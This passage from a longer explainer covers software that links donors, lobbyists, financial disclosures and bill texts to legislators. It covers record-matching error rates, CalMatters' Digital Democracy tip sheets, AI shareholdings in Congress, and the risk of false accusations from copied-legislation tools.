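| Same name and address, different employer | 900 × 8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 10,000 = 216 | 99.5% |

If one person in 1,000 has this name, a file of 10,000 donors will contain about ten other people who have it. This is why the figure in the first row is only 8%, even though the name matches perfectly.

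Splink does the same calculation with base-2 logarithms so that it can add the evidence. The third row becomes −13.3 for the starting odds, +9.8 for the name, −2.3 for the address and +6.1 for the employer. The total is 0.3, which means the odds are slightly better than even, and each extra point would double them.

The multiplication assumes that the fields are independent, which is often false within a family. If Bob Smith and his son Bob live together and work for the family firm, all three fields agree, and the model gives odds of about 50,000 to 1 that their records belong to one person. A date of birth would separate them, but many donation records don't include one.

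Matching names also requires a rule for partial agreement. Software often scores how similar two names look, but *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) shows that these scores can be misleading. On one common scale, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50. When the records describe people, other fields, such as birth year, can usually make up for this. Organisations are harder to match because they have abbreviations, former names and local branches, and no birth year.

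Language models have greatly improved the matching of names across records. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes software that first lists candidates with similar meanings or spellings. A second model then reads each possible pair together and scores it. The software matched "Airlines for America" to campaign finance records under its former name, the Air Transport Association of America, which a comparison of spelling would probably miss.

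In a test that matched organisations named in court briefs to campaign finance records, EnsembleLink was correct 96% of the time. Fuzzylink, which uses a language model to label training examples, was correct 92% of the time, and fastLink, an implementation of the 1969 model, 28%. The test covered about 100 organisations, so the gap between EnsembleLink and Fuzzylink amounts to roughly four of them and is much less convincing than the gap between either one and fastLink.

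But every organisation in that test had a correct match to find. Many people who testify at a legislative hearing have never given to a campaign, so the correct result for them is "no match". Dasanaike later ran a harder test with North Carolina voters, removing the correct record for one voter in five. When none of the methods could use labelled examples to set their thresholds, fastLink and Splink did better than the newer EnsembleLink, so a newer model is not necessarily the safer choice for linking named people.

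### How one wrong link spreads

After scoring the pairs of records, a program has to use the probabilities to decide which records belong to the same person. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, which joins prison, probation and court records, treats any pair above a threshold as the same person and gives that person a new identifier. Anything later attached to the identifier applies to all the records under it.

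Suppose the second Bob Smith is a retired nurse. The property manager has given to six legislators and the nurse to five others. Six legislators make 15 pairs who share the manager as a donor, and five make 10 pairs who share the nurse. If a program wrongly treats the two men as one donor, that donor appears to have given to 11 legislators, who make 55 pairs. This one error would add 30 false connections to a diagram of the network.

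Apart from the harm to anyone wrongly named, the error also makes totals by industry wrong, even if they name no donors. A tool that groups donors by employer would count the nurse's money as landlord money in five more legislators' accounts. A third record that resembles the nurse's may join the same cluster even if it looks nothing like the manager's.

Binette and Steorts warn that analysts who ignore this uncertainty will be overconfident in their results. One remedy is to keep the probabilities and repeat the analysis many times. At 56%, the two Bob Smiths would be treated as one person in 56 of every 100 runs and as two people in the rest. A finding that appears only when they are treated as one person depends on an uncertain match.

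### Digital Democracy

CalMatters' Digital Democracy is probably the most ambitious system now in use for linking these records. Former state senator Sam Blakeslee and Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, launched an earlier version at California Polytechnic State University in 2015. CalMatters took over the project in 2023 and rebuilt it with the university and a web company, according to CalMatters' *About Digital Democracy*. The non-profit newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat now has a version for Hawaii, and CalMatters (2026) announced a grant of $1.8 million a year for five years to expand to other states.

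Digital Democracy combines about 100 data feeds, covering bills, votes, hearings, donations, gifts, sponsored travel and payments that legislators ask others to make. CalMatters uses the oil company Chevron as an example of what a search should bring together. The company's lobbyists and donations are in the secretary of state's records, its testimony is in hearing transcripts, its gifts and sponsored trips are on ethics forms, and its positions on bills are on the legislature's website. To show all of this on one page, the database has to match dozens of separate entries to Chevron.

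The project uses face recognition to identify people who speak at hearings, and human editors then confirm the matches. This helps show whether two witnesses with the same name are the same person. By the launch in March 2024, the project had processed more than 1,600 hours of video and identified more than 12,000 people. The developers also gave the program lists of legislators and registered lobbyists, since identifying them correctly matters most.

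Face recognition can't connect a witness to a donor, however, because a campaign finance filing has no photograph. That link still depends on matching names and any other details the two records share.

CalMatters uses software and human judgement to decide which organisation names to group together. It counts the Association for Commuter Transportation and its Southern California chapter as one entity, but keeps the US Chamber of Commerce separate from the San Luis Obispo Chamber of Commerce. Someone has to know that the Southern California group is part of its parent organisation and that the local chamber is independent, because the names alone don't show this.

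OpenSecrets staff sort donors by hand into 438 business categories, which are grouped into industries and then into 20 sectors. Donors not yet sorted are marked "Uncoded". Each donor's category reflects the donor's main economic interest. This makes sense for most donors, but a landlord who also owns restaurants gets only one category. If that landlord donates because of a bill on restaurant wages, the money may still count as coming from property.

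The donor's category is also a weak substitute for its position on a particular bill. California's records of who supported or opposed each bill let a tool compare a vote with what an organisation asked for. If the Landlords' League registered no position on Marsh's bill, the tool would have to assume one from the League's line of business.

### Tip sheets for reporters

Digital Democracy also has a password-protected section where reporters can read tip sheets, which are lists of possible stories generated by software. The idea came from the university team, which had found that a searchable website had little impact because it relied on motivated citizens to search it. The team then tried generating short articles, but early feedback suggested that journalists would rather have the source material and write their own.

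The team built a prototype called AI4Reporters, which produced a page about each discussion of a bill. The page listed the votes, useful quotes and the lawmakers' main donors. The prototype also checked for "triggers" such as a close vote, a member breaking with their party, or an argument with a witness. *Feature Engineering for US State Legislative Hearings* (2021) describes related work on recognising which organisation a speaker represented, how engaged legislators were, and who was absent.

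In *Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet*, Howe, Robertson and colleagues (2022) surveyed 193 journalists and interviewed ten about what they wanted from such a tool. Only 37% of those surveyed said they had the resources to cover the legislature well, and 91% said they would probably use a system with the features described.

That 91% is optimistic. The survey reached 4,296 addresses, and the 4.5% who completed it were probably more interested than the rest. None of them had used the tool. To find out what journalists would do with it, the interviewers only showed them examples.

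Survey respondents particularly valued alerts they could customise by person, issue or region, and were less enthusiastic about having software identify large patterns for them. In the interviews, several journalists objected to a headline that called a vote "controversial" because they didn't see how an algorithm could justify the word, and the team removed it. An editor also disliked a "participation score" based partly on how long a legislator spoke, since a long speech may contribute very little.

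Reporters disagreed about the alignment meter, a feature that compares a legislator's votes with an organisation's official positions. In the simplest version of such a score, a legislator who voted the organisation's way on 14 of 20 bills would get 70%. Reporters based at the Capitol liked the idea of tracing relationships between money and power, but a television reporter with 90 seconds to fill said the meter would never make it into a story.

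A score of 70% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. When CalMatters calculated how often legislators voted together, a liberal Democrat from San Francisco and a Republican from Fresno agreed 63% of the time. Many bills are uncontentious, so legislators normally agree with almost any organisation some of the time. Marsh's 70% would be more interesting if other members of the same party averaged 40%.

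The version CalMatters now runs looks for similar patterns, which its staff call "phenoms". Newspack's *How CalMatters drove subscriber and donation growth with their new newsletter* lists examples including an unusually long speech, a vote that departs from a legislator's history, and a bill almost completely rewritten at the last minute. According to GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*, the machine-learning model also checks whether a legislator voted against the interests of their top donors, whether financial interests line up with particular votes, and whether a legislator keeps abstaining.

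At first the model produced leads that Sisi Wei, CalMatters' chief impact officer, called "boring." Unusual patterns are easy to find in a database this large, and most of them don't matter. Journalists marked which leads were newsworthy, and the developers retrained the model on their answers. This should make the leads more useful, but it also fits the model to the journalists' existing tastes. If they rarely pick leads about water districts, the model will probably produce fewer of them.

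The best-known result concerns legislators who stopped bills by not voting. Suppose a committee has nine members and a bill needs five votes to pass. If four members vote yes and five don't vote, the bill fails without any votes against it. One missed vote shows little, because the member may have been ill or at another hearing. A tool can compare how often a member misses votes on bills that pass and on bills that narrowly fail, then check whether the member was in the building that day. If a member misses 4% of votes on bills that pass and 30% on bills that narrowly fail, a reporter has good reason to ask why.

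CalMatters' model flagged a pattern of this kind, and reporters spent months investigating it. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* describes a related year-long investigation that followed grieving parents as they discovered how legislators killed popular fentanyl bills by not voting. The pattern would have been hard to find by attending hearings one at a time.

No published account of the system appears to give a hit rate, the share of tips that are correct or lead to a story. JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, a profile from a programme at the London School of Economics, reports that CalMatters had trained more than 60 outside reporters, who were "starting to do a few stories". That shows some demand but not how many tips reporters had to read for each story. CalMatters could measure the hit rate by recording what happened to a few hundred consecutive tips, including those editors dismissed.

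The accounts also differ on what kind of AI is involved. GIJN reports that Digital Democracy uses generative AI only for transcription and in-house models for analysis. JournalismAI quotes CalMatters' director of special projects, Ramsey Isler, as saying that OpenAI's language models process bills and transcripts for the tip sheets. The system may have changed between the two accounts. The difference affects how easily a reporter can check a tip, since a rule about missed votes is simpler to inspect than a language model's interpretation of a transcript.

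CalMatters does not make the tips public. Its chief executive, Neil Chase, compares them to a reporter's notebook: "They are notes. They are not facts." For the project's public newsletter, AI suggests three quotes from each legislator and an editor chooses one. Each quote has a number used to retrieve its exact words from the database, so the software can't change them.

### Asking a database a question

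DataTalk, a chatbot from Stanford University, is for reporters who have questions about federal campaign finance but can't write database code. Anyone can ask it, for example, how much money a candidate for Congress has raised from outside their state. Stanford HAI's *A Trustworthy AI Assistant for Investigative Journalists* (2025) explains that DataTalk uses a language model to search the data, then shows the code it ran, describes that code in plain English, and lists limitations of the analysis.

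Showing the code makes some mistakes much easier to catch. Suppose a reporter asks how much landlords have given to a candidate, and the chatbot adds up donations from people whose employer has "realty" in its name. The total might look reasonable, but anyone who reads the description will see that it leaves out a landlord called Hillside Homes, and can ask again.

The code doesn't reveal errors that were already in the data. If the database lists two people named Bob Smith under one identifier, even a correct query will add their donations together. To catch this, a reporter would have to check the individual records behind the total, which is worth doing for any name that will appear in print.

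In late 2024, students in a Stanford journalism class used the chatbot DataTalk for three stories that local newsrooms published, including one comparing the donors of two candidates in Hawaii. The students checked every story by hand and repeated the analysis with their own code. The article doesn't include how often DataTalk was wrong, so the stories are better evidence of its usefulness than of its accuracy.

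DataTalk's developers also needed help from Derek Willis, a journalist who has worked on campaign finance data for many years. He wrote instructions on which tables to use and how to interpret ordinary questions. Simpler data may need less preparation, but a newsroom can't assume that a chatbot that can write database code will correctly interpret a complicated set of filings.

### Matching shareholdings to committees, bills and votes

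Unlike donations, which go to a campaign, shares and property can make a legislator personally richer. To look for conflicts, a tool has to read what a legislator's household owns, identify the company behind each asset, classify that company by industry, and find the committees, bills or votes that could affect it.

Sludge, a news site that investigates money in politics, reported in September 2026 that at least 105 members of Congress, about one in five, had household investments in AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers, data centre companies or specialised AI firms (Moore, 2026, *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry*). These investments were worth between $75 million and $287 million in total. At least 44 of the 105 members sat on committees that deal with AI safety, consumer protection, semiconductors or trade with China.

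The analysis used members' financial disclosures, which also cover their spouses and dependent children. These forms give values only in bands, such as $1,001 to $15,000. Ten holdings in that band could be worth anything from $10,010 to $150,000 in total, and better software can't narrow that range.

An updated October count in *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* (Moore and Shaw, 2026) found that 106 members had combined holdings of between $82.8 million and $325 million. Two households account for about half of that. Nancy Pelosi's household reported $28.4 million to $134.9 million, nearly all in the large technology companies, and Josh Gottheimer's reported $8.5 million to $38 million. Most of the other 104 members hold far less than the total suggests.

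The result also depends on which companies count. More than 90% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so its shares are a fairly direct investment in AI. Amazon also sells groceries and delivers parcels, but the totals include the full value of its shares. Excluding general technology companies would probably reduce the totals a lot, since six companies account for more than half of the value.

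Moore and Shaw report that around one in five members of the key committees owns AI shares, about the same proportion as in Congress as a whole. These figures therefore give no sign that AI investors are more common on the committees that oversee AI. Committee members who own AI shares still have a potential conflict of interest, and no law stops them from owning shares in companies they oversee.

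A committee seat is also a weak link to any particular decision. A stronger match would show that a member sponsored, amended or voted on a bill affecting the company. Even then, somebody has to work out whether the bill would raise or lower the share price. Limits on new data centres could hurt Nvidia by reducing demand for chips, but they might help a company that already owns data centres by limiting its competition.

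Reports of stock trades include dates, so a program can check whether a trade came shortly before a hearing, a vote or a government contract. Members of Congress generally have up to 45 days to report a trade. Moore and Shaw report that the spouse of Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, bought up to $250,000 of stock in Elon Musk's company xAI in December 2025. Days later the Pentagon announced that it would integrate xAI's technology. The timing gives reporters a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that either spouse knew about the announcement in advance.

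Excluding holdings below a minimum value reduces the number of matches but can hide interesting cases. The spouse of Representative Anna Paulina Luna owns 10% of Nokturnal AI, a company the Pentagon chose for a drone programme, but the disclosure valued that stake at $1,000 or less. A program that excluded small holdings would miss it. Private companies have no public share price, so the reported value may be a poor guide to what a stake could later be worth.

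Some benefits go to people other than legislators and their families. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, found that a dozen congressional aides took an industry-funded trip to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. These companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A database that links gifts only to the legislators who received them would not connect this trip to the federal AI bill, even though aides often do much of the drafting.

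### Reading and checking the forms

Extracting data from disclosure forms can also be difficult. CalMatters tried to digitise a set of them with generative AI but couldn't extract the data reliably, according to GIJN. The newsroom went back to PDF Plumber, a free program, written by a journalist, that copies text and tables from PDFs.

A program of this type reads the characters stored in the file, so when it fails, it usually leaves a gap or a jumbled table that a person will notice. A language model can invent a believable company name or amount to fill the same gap. But the older type of program can't read a photograph of a handwritten form unless other software first converts the image to text. GIJN doesn't name the model that failed or give its error rate. Current models would probably do better, but a newsroom would still need to compare a sample of their output with the original forms.

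Copying a declaration accurately doesn't reveal what the official left out. Governments can find omissions more easily than reporters because they can search records that reporters can't. In Ukraine, officials file their declarations electronically, and the National Agency on Corruption Prevention runs an automated check known as "logical and arithmetic control". The software compares the entries in a declaration with each other, with earlier declarations, and with state registers of things like property and vehicles. Discrepancies raise a risk score, which helps staff decide which declarations to examine in full.

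If Marsh lived in Ukraine and left six rental flats off the declaration, a search of the property register could reveal them. But the register might be out of date and still list a flat Marsh had sold, so a person still has to investigate. This check mainly tests whether the declaration is complete, and would not show whether owning the flats affected Marsh's position on mould claims.

### Did the money change the vote?

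CalMatters reporter Ryan Sabalow used Digital Democracy to examine a wildfire liability bill that had died in committee. The database immediately showed that committee members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill, according to the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026). The money may have affected the result, but the unions may also have donated to politicians who already agreed with them, and some members may represent districts where many people work in the oil industry.

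An invented example shows how large the difference can be. The Landlords' League gives money to 60 of a chamber's 100 members, and the chamber then votes on Marsh's bill. The table separates members who supported landlords before receiving any League money from those who did not.

| | Received League money | Of these, voted for the bill | Received none | Of these, voted for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
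| Already supported landlords | 50 | 45 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Did not | 10 | 3 (30%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All members | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 18 (45%) |

The rows above the bottom one show that League money made no difference to the vote within each group of members. In the bottom row, support for the bill is nearly twice as high among members who received money because those who already supported landlords were more likely both to receive it and to vote for the bill.

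A real analysis would be less clear-cut, because researchers can measure party and voting history but not a member's private conversation with a brother-in-law who is a landlord. Separating members by their voting record would also hide part of the League's influence if its money had already changed those votes a few years ago.

The donor's aim may also be unclear. Kim and colleagues found only a weak relationship between groups' donations and the positions those groups took on bills. A company might give to both parties to keep access to whoever wins, or give to a committee chair because of a different bill.

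A program can't reliably predict a legislator's position from a list of their shares. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology news site, identified ten members of Congress who had investments in AI or data centres but had sponsored bills to slow data centre construction or expressed scepticism about it. These members appear to have acted against their own investments, though the ten cases don't show that shareholdings never affect votes.

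Following the same legislators over time gives better evidence. Suppose a group of legislators votes the League's way 50% of the time before receiving its money and 60% afterwards. Over the same period, similar legislators who receive nothing go from 50% to 57%. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves three percentage points that the money might explain, instead of ten. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the money, which is doubtful if the League is good at identifying legislators who are already moving toward its view.

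The comparison is more convincing when the change in money comes from something neither the donor nor the legislator chose. If a court ruling suddenly lowers the limit on donations, members who relied on large cheques from the League will lose more than those who didn't. Researchers can then see whether the members who lost more start voting differently. They still have to rule out other changes at the same time, such as an election or a rise in rents.

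An experiment could remove most of these doubts, but researchers can't hand out campaign donations at random to see which legislators change their votes. They can have constituents request meetings and randomly vary whether the request mentions that the constituents are donors. If the offices told about the donations offer meetings with more senior people, the donations have bought access. The experiment would not measure whether those meetings change votes.

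Researchers could compare a legislator's votes before and after the household buys or sells shares, using colleagues whose holdings did not change as a comparison group. A legislator who sells every technology share and keeps voting the same way probably had other reasons for those votes. A change in voting after a sale would be harder to interpret, because a legislator who has lost faith in the industry might sell the shares and start voting for stricter rules at about the same time.

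## How often would these tools accuse the wrong person?

A tool that compares every legislator with every interest group makes so many comparisons that even a low error rate produces many errors. Suresh and colleagues built software that matched MEPs with lobbies by comparing the meaning of their texts, and they published enough figures to estimate the number of errors.

The researchers found Twitter accounts for 666 MEPs and 1,676 lobbies, which make 1,116,216 possible pairs. In 8,754 of those pairs, one side had retweeted the other, a base rate of about 0.8%. At the threshold the researchers chose, the software flagged 32.5% of the pairs with a retweet and 5% of all other pairs.

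| | Retweeted | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the pair | 2,845 | 55,373 | 58,218 |
| Software does not flag it | 5,909 | 1,052,089 | 1,057,998 |
| Total | 8,754 | 1,107,462 | 1,116,216 |

Retweets would confirm 2,845 of the 58,218 flagged pairs, a precision of about 5%. The average MEP would have 87 flagged lobbies, only four of them confirmed. Picking pairs at random would give a precision of 0.8%, so the software makes a search about six times more efficient. That could help a reporter decide where to look, but printing the list would be reckless.

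The calculation assumes that the published rates hold for every MEP and lobby with an account. If the researchers tested a smaller set, the counts would change, but precision would stay near 5% unless retweets were much more common in that set.

It also treats a retweet as the correct answer, which understates the software's accuracy because an MEP and a lobby can agree about plastic waste for five years without either retweeting the other. The researchers read a small sample of matched texts and judged most of the matches reasonable and only a few false. They don't give the numbers, but the share of flags that reflect real agreement is probably well above 5%.

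The share that reflects influence could be lower still. Suppose that one pair in 1,000 involved a lobby that changed what an MEP did, and that the software flagged all of those pairs and 5% of the rest. About 1,100 of its nearly 57,000 flags would be cases of influence, a precision of 2%. The one-in-1,000 rate is a guess, because nobody knows the true figure.

### What a stricter threshold would do

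If the software flagged only 0.1% of the pairs without a retweet, the number of unconfirmed flags would fall from 55,373 to 1,107. Precision would then depend on how many true links the software still found. Suresh and colleagues don't report that number, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Share of retweet links found | Confirmed flags | Other flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 2,845 | 1,107 | 72% |
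| 10% | 875 | 1,107 | 44% |
| 3% | 263 | 1,107 | 19% |

The top row is far too optimistic because it assumes that a much stricter threshold would lose no true links. The bottom row is probably the closest. Averaged over all thresholds that flag between 0% and 5% of the other pairs, the software found about 20% of the links, compared with 32.5% at the loosest of those thresholds. On a simple curve that fits both figures, the software would find roughly 3% of the links at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The real curve may have a different shape, but on this estimate four out of five flagged pairs would still lack a retweet.

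In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), Kim, Griggs and colleagues measured precision directly, using subsections of bills from the 2009–2010 US Congress. They removed subsections with boilerplate headings, then used embeddings to find pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85. Trained readers labelled a random sample of these pairs and discarded any that were still boilerplate. Of the 4,721 that remained, 17% were identical and 51% had no policy idea in common. A tool that reported every pair at or above 0.85 would therefore have been wrong about half the time. That figure doesn't include mistakes about who wrote either bill.

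The labels helped produce a better tool, a model trained partly on them that sorted new pairs into five levels of similarity with 89% accuracy and was especially good at recognising unrelated pairs. But its accuracy fell to 52% on longer sections of health care bills, which other researchers had labelled using different categories. A newsroom can't assume that an error rate measured on one set of documents will apply to its own.

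Most newsrooms have even less information than that. CalMatters' methodology for Digital Democracy gives no error rate for its links, and the newspapers' explanation of their system gives none for its matches. CalMatters does say that transcription software commonly gets 10% or 20% of a recording wrong before people correct it.

One simple way to measure false positives is to run a tool on documents that can't contain what it looks for. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) did this with software that looks for AI-written paragraphs in British and Swedish parliamentary documents. Any paragraph it flagged from before such AI existed had to be a mistake, and it flagged few. A newsroom could similarly compare an interest group's model bill with bills from the years before the group wrote it. Legislators can't have copied a text that didn't exist yet, so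 each match would be boilerplate, a coincidence, or language the group had taken from a legislature.

### Real matches that lead to false accusations

Some of the most damaging mistakes would come from accurate matches, where the two texts do share wording but the obvious explanation for it is wrong.

Standard legal phrasing is the most common reason these tools would accuse the wrong person. Linder and colleagues call text that has nothing to do with a bill's policy "perhaps the primary" limitation on detecting copied policies. Removing opening formulas and section headings doesn't solve the problem, because substantive parts of a bill can be standard too. Most opioid bills include the same definition of an opioid, according to the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022). In an example from Kim, Griggs and colleagues,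 two wilderness bills require the government to file a map and a legal description with the same two committees. A bill that protects a piece of land has to identify the land, so the shared clause is very weak evidence of who drafted either bill.

Other bills match because they have a common source and are supposed to match. One model bill in the newspapers' investigation made it easier for doctors to work in several states, which is only possible if those states pass similar laws. Tennessee senator Bo Watson defended it on those grounds in an interview that the Center for Public Integrity published. A tool would correctly detect that the sponsors in the states that joined had all used the same text, and it would flag them. But rewriting the bill to look original might have stopped it from working.

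A group may also have copied the legislator. The best-documented case is the "Stand Your Ground" law on self-defence, which Florida passed before ALEC adopted it as a model. But *"Smart" ALEC?* (2012), an article on Harvard Law School's journals website, reported opponents' claim that ALEC wrote a very similar model first and Florida passed the law a few months later, in 2006. ALEC (2012) replied that Florida's law was the basis for its model, "not the other way around".

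ALEC was right that Florida's bill came before its own model, and its critics agree. ALEC Exposed's *ALEC Castle Doctrine* says the Florida bill "became the ALEC model" and dates the governor's signature to April 2005. *Super Interest Groups and the Diffusion of Stand Your Ground Laws* (DeMora, Collingwood and Ninci, 2019) also puts ALEC's adoption shortly after the signing. A program that compared the two texts and ignored the dates would have flagged the Florida sponsors for copying a model based on their own law.

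However, that would not clear the sponsors of working with an interest group. The Nation's *How ALEC Took Florida's 'License to Kill' Law National* reports that they worked closely with Marion Hammer, a National Rifle Association lobbyist, to pass the law. Both sponsors were also active members of ALEC. The match would have led a reporter to a real story about lobbying but named the wrong group as the author.

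Later bills are harder to judge. DeMora and colleagues used plagiarism software to compare ALEC's model with 131 Stand Your Ground bills introduced between 2005 and 2017. About a quarter shared at least 30% of their text with the model, and one West Virginia bill was about 80% identical to it. A bill copied directly from Florida's statute could get a similar score. ALEC promoted the law, so it is a likely source for many of these bills, but the percentage alone doesn't show that a particular sponsor used ALEC's model.

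Shared ideology also produces matches. Melissa Melendez, a California assemblywoman, told the newspapers that she started with a specific goal and then found a model bill by searching online or contacting think tanks. By her account, the model bill gave her wording for something she already wanted. Linder and colleagues found that legislators with similar views tend to share more text, which suggests that cases like hers are common. When a tool flags a conservative's bill for resembling a conservative group's model bill, the match may reflect only their shared ideology.

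Tools that compare meaning can also pair a legislator with an opponent, as happened with the speech and the position paper on Privacy Shield. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a fixed-length embedding may not hold enough information to represent a negation. A tenants' union that has campaigned on mould for years would have many papers on the subject, so Representative Marsh's speech in favour of shorter time limits might match the union's papers as closely as it matches the Landlords' League's.

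Mistaken identity is different because the connection itself is false. A tool can confuse two donors called Bob Smith. CalMatters also warns that its transcripts can contain the wrong name if a witness mumbles or the software misspells it. People make such mistakes without software too. In 2025 left-wing organisations claimed that Monika Hohlmeier, a German MEP, sat on the board of the agribusiness company BayWa. Brussels Signal's *Commission 'green' shadow lobby scandal slips into mud-slinging match* (2025) reported that this was allegedly incorrect. A program that joined lists of company directors to lists of MEPs could make the same kind of error about dozens of people at once.

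### When a missing record looks like guilt

Tools that score legislators must decide how to treat missing records, and a bad choice can make an innocent gap look like misconduct. Five environmental groups publish an EU Parliament Scoreboard that rates MEPs from 0 to 100 on how closely their votes match the groups' positions. MEPs who missed a vote scored 0, whatever the reason. After complaints, the groups defended the method in CAN Europe's *Response to Concerns over EU Parliament Scoreboard Methodology Regarding MEP Absences*. Their published methodology had explained the scoring, but someone who sees only the final number can't tell an MEP who opposed every environmental law from one who was in hospital.

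Counting absences as zeros can greatly lower an average score. An MEP who votes with the groups on eight files and misses two through illness scores 80 if the absences count as zeros and 100 if they are left out.

A newer website, MP of the Week, has a similar problem with meetings. It compares MEPs' declared lobby meetings, taken from official data, with the laws on which they act as shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate for their party. MP of the Week's *Axel Voss* (2026) gives a German MEP a "compliance" figure of 50%, because two of his four files had at least one related meeting on record. A low figure may mean only that no lobby meetings took place on those files, and the software can't match meetings declared without a procedure code. The page clearly discloses both limits, but the word "compliance" makes it sound as though he broke the rules half the time, and a less alarming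 name would reduce the need for the warning.

### How legislators respond

Many legislators who copy model bills don't think they have done anything wrong. Reporters on the newspapers' investigation interviewed 44 who had sponsored or signed on to one. Most knew which organisation had written the bill and had no objection to using it. "We should not spend all of our time creating the wheel," said James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York. Others argued that interest groups have more time than legislators to study what a bill would do. Legislators who never returned a reporter's call may have felt differently.

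A quarter of the 44 legislators said they couldn't remember where the idea for their bill came from, and several hadn't realised that a special interest group wrote it. This makes a legislator's denial hard to interpret. Kay Khan, a Massachusetts representative, first said that she and a colleague had written a bill to tax sugary drinks. After a reporter pressed her and she spoke to an aide, she said the American Heart Association had apparently been "in the background helping us", which she may not have known when she first answered.

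The MEP Malcolm Harbour responded to LobbyPlag's figures by saying that he had consulted widely. He also told Hastings that he would voluntarily register all his meetings with interest groups. If he did, readers could check whether he had met consumer groups as well as companies. But the register would not explain why some amendments used companies' exact words, and a public consultation doesn't oblige an MEP to give every side equal weight.

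LobbyPlag ranked the Belgian MEP Louis Michel second among the MEPs whose amendments would do most to weaken data privacy. When a Flemish television programme questioned him, he angrily denied having met any lobbyists, then blamed his assistant for submitting the industry's amendments without his knowledge, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Belgian MEP in lobby amendments scandal* (2013). Michel withdrew 80 to 90 amendments and the assistant resigned. The assistant said he had acted in good faith while Michel was away and the deadline was close. Other Belgian MEPs doubted the story because a member has to sign a paper copy of each amendment, and Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint alleging that Michel had broken the Parliament's code of conduct.

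The software had found a real problem, since Michel disowned many of the amendments. But it could not have shown who in his office had dealt with the lobbyists. Records usually carry the legislator's name even when an aide did the work, and in this case the aide lost his job.

The numbers also changed meaning as they spread. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 229 amendments in Michel's name, 158 of them strongly anti-privacy. EUobserver described a media storm over claims that his office had "copy-pasted over 150 business-friendly amendments". Some or all of the 158 may have been copied, but an amendment can weaken privacy without a lobbyist having written it, so establishing copying would have required comparing each one with a lobby's text.

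Monica Horten, a researcher who had studied lobbying on an earlier EU telecoms law, thought lists of copied amendments were useful as a warning but missed too much. *EU privacy lobbying amendments* (Horten, 2013) points out that MEPs had also proposed a striking number of amendments based on text from non-profit groups, and asks whether copying is bad only when companies do it. Horten thought critics needed to explain what each amendment would do and why that was harmful, and that a bare accusation of lobbying could be "an activist own goal". This is a good test for any flagged text. A critic who thinks Marsh's bill is bad for tenants can say so without proving who wrote it, and the League's authorship may not be much of a scandal if the bill is harmless.

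### Safeguards before publication

A high similarity threshold is the easiest safeguard, but it only removes weak matches. It would not protect the Florida sponsors or states that deliberately passed the same law on doctors, because those texts match closely for innocent reasons. It also misses a lot of real copying, as the newspapers' strict cutoff did.

Suresh and colleagues published only totals, which protects individuals and lets some errors cancel out, but not others, including the software's bias towards MEPs who produce more text. The researchers adjusted their party results for the number of MEPs in each party but not for how much those MEPs said, so a party of talkative members could appear closer to lobbies than it is. Totals are also of little use to a voter who wants to know about one MEP. The researchers released data so that others could reproduce the work, and someone less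 careful could use it to rebuild the list of names.

Showing the matched text, as Data Science for Social Good did with the Legislative Influence Detector, lets readers spot boilerplate and opposite positions themselves. This is harder when a tool compares summaries, as the MEP study did, because a chatbot wrote the matching sentences, not the politician. A publisher should show the original speech and, if copyright permits, the lobby's original paper. Suresh and colleagues released only summaries and web links for the lobbies' papers, so readers have to follow a link to check one. Even complete originals won't show which text came first or whether two records refer to the same person.

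Human checking can catch nearly every kind of error described here, given enough time. At ten minutes a flag, reading all 58,218 flags from the MEP study would take about 9,700 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The stricter threshold would leave roughly 1,400 flags, which one person could read in six weeks. But one reader isn't always enough. In the study of congressional bills, pairs of trained annotators labeled 4,571 comparisons, and about 11% needed a third person or the researchers to settle the label. The annotators were judging only how similar two passages were, which is much easier than judging whether a lobbyist influenced someone.

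Asking the legislator before publication is the best way to find errors that don't show up in the documents. Marsh could produce a speech from ten years ago that used the same words, or an email showing that the League had asked for a copy of the draft. Kristian Hernández, a reporter quoted by the National Press Foundation, recommends calling legislators and lobbyists on both sides and asking where a bill came from. He also suggests visiting them, because some won't put an answer in writing. This works for a story about one bill but not for a database, since the newspapers found 10,000 copied bills and interviewed only 44 legislators.

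Some automated projects publish first and invite corrections afterwards. MP of the Week has a link for reporting errors, and its *Methodology & caveats* sets out the exact rules behind its figures and makes the code public. The Brazilian project Serenata de Amor, which began in 2016, uses a program called Rosie to find suspicious expense claims by members of the lower house and post them on Twitter. According to HackerNoon's *How an artificial intelligence project is helping*, the posts include the question "Can you help me?" to signal that a person still needs to check the claim. This is an inexpensive way to get many people to look at the evidence. But the politician has to answer a public suspicion before anyone has investigated it, and people who see the first post may never see the correction.

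### Legal risk

A publisher can get into trouble for an accusation it only implies. A headline, a diagram with arrows or a column labelled "influence" can suggest that Marsh sold the League a law, even if the article itself says only that the two texts share 180 words.

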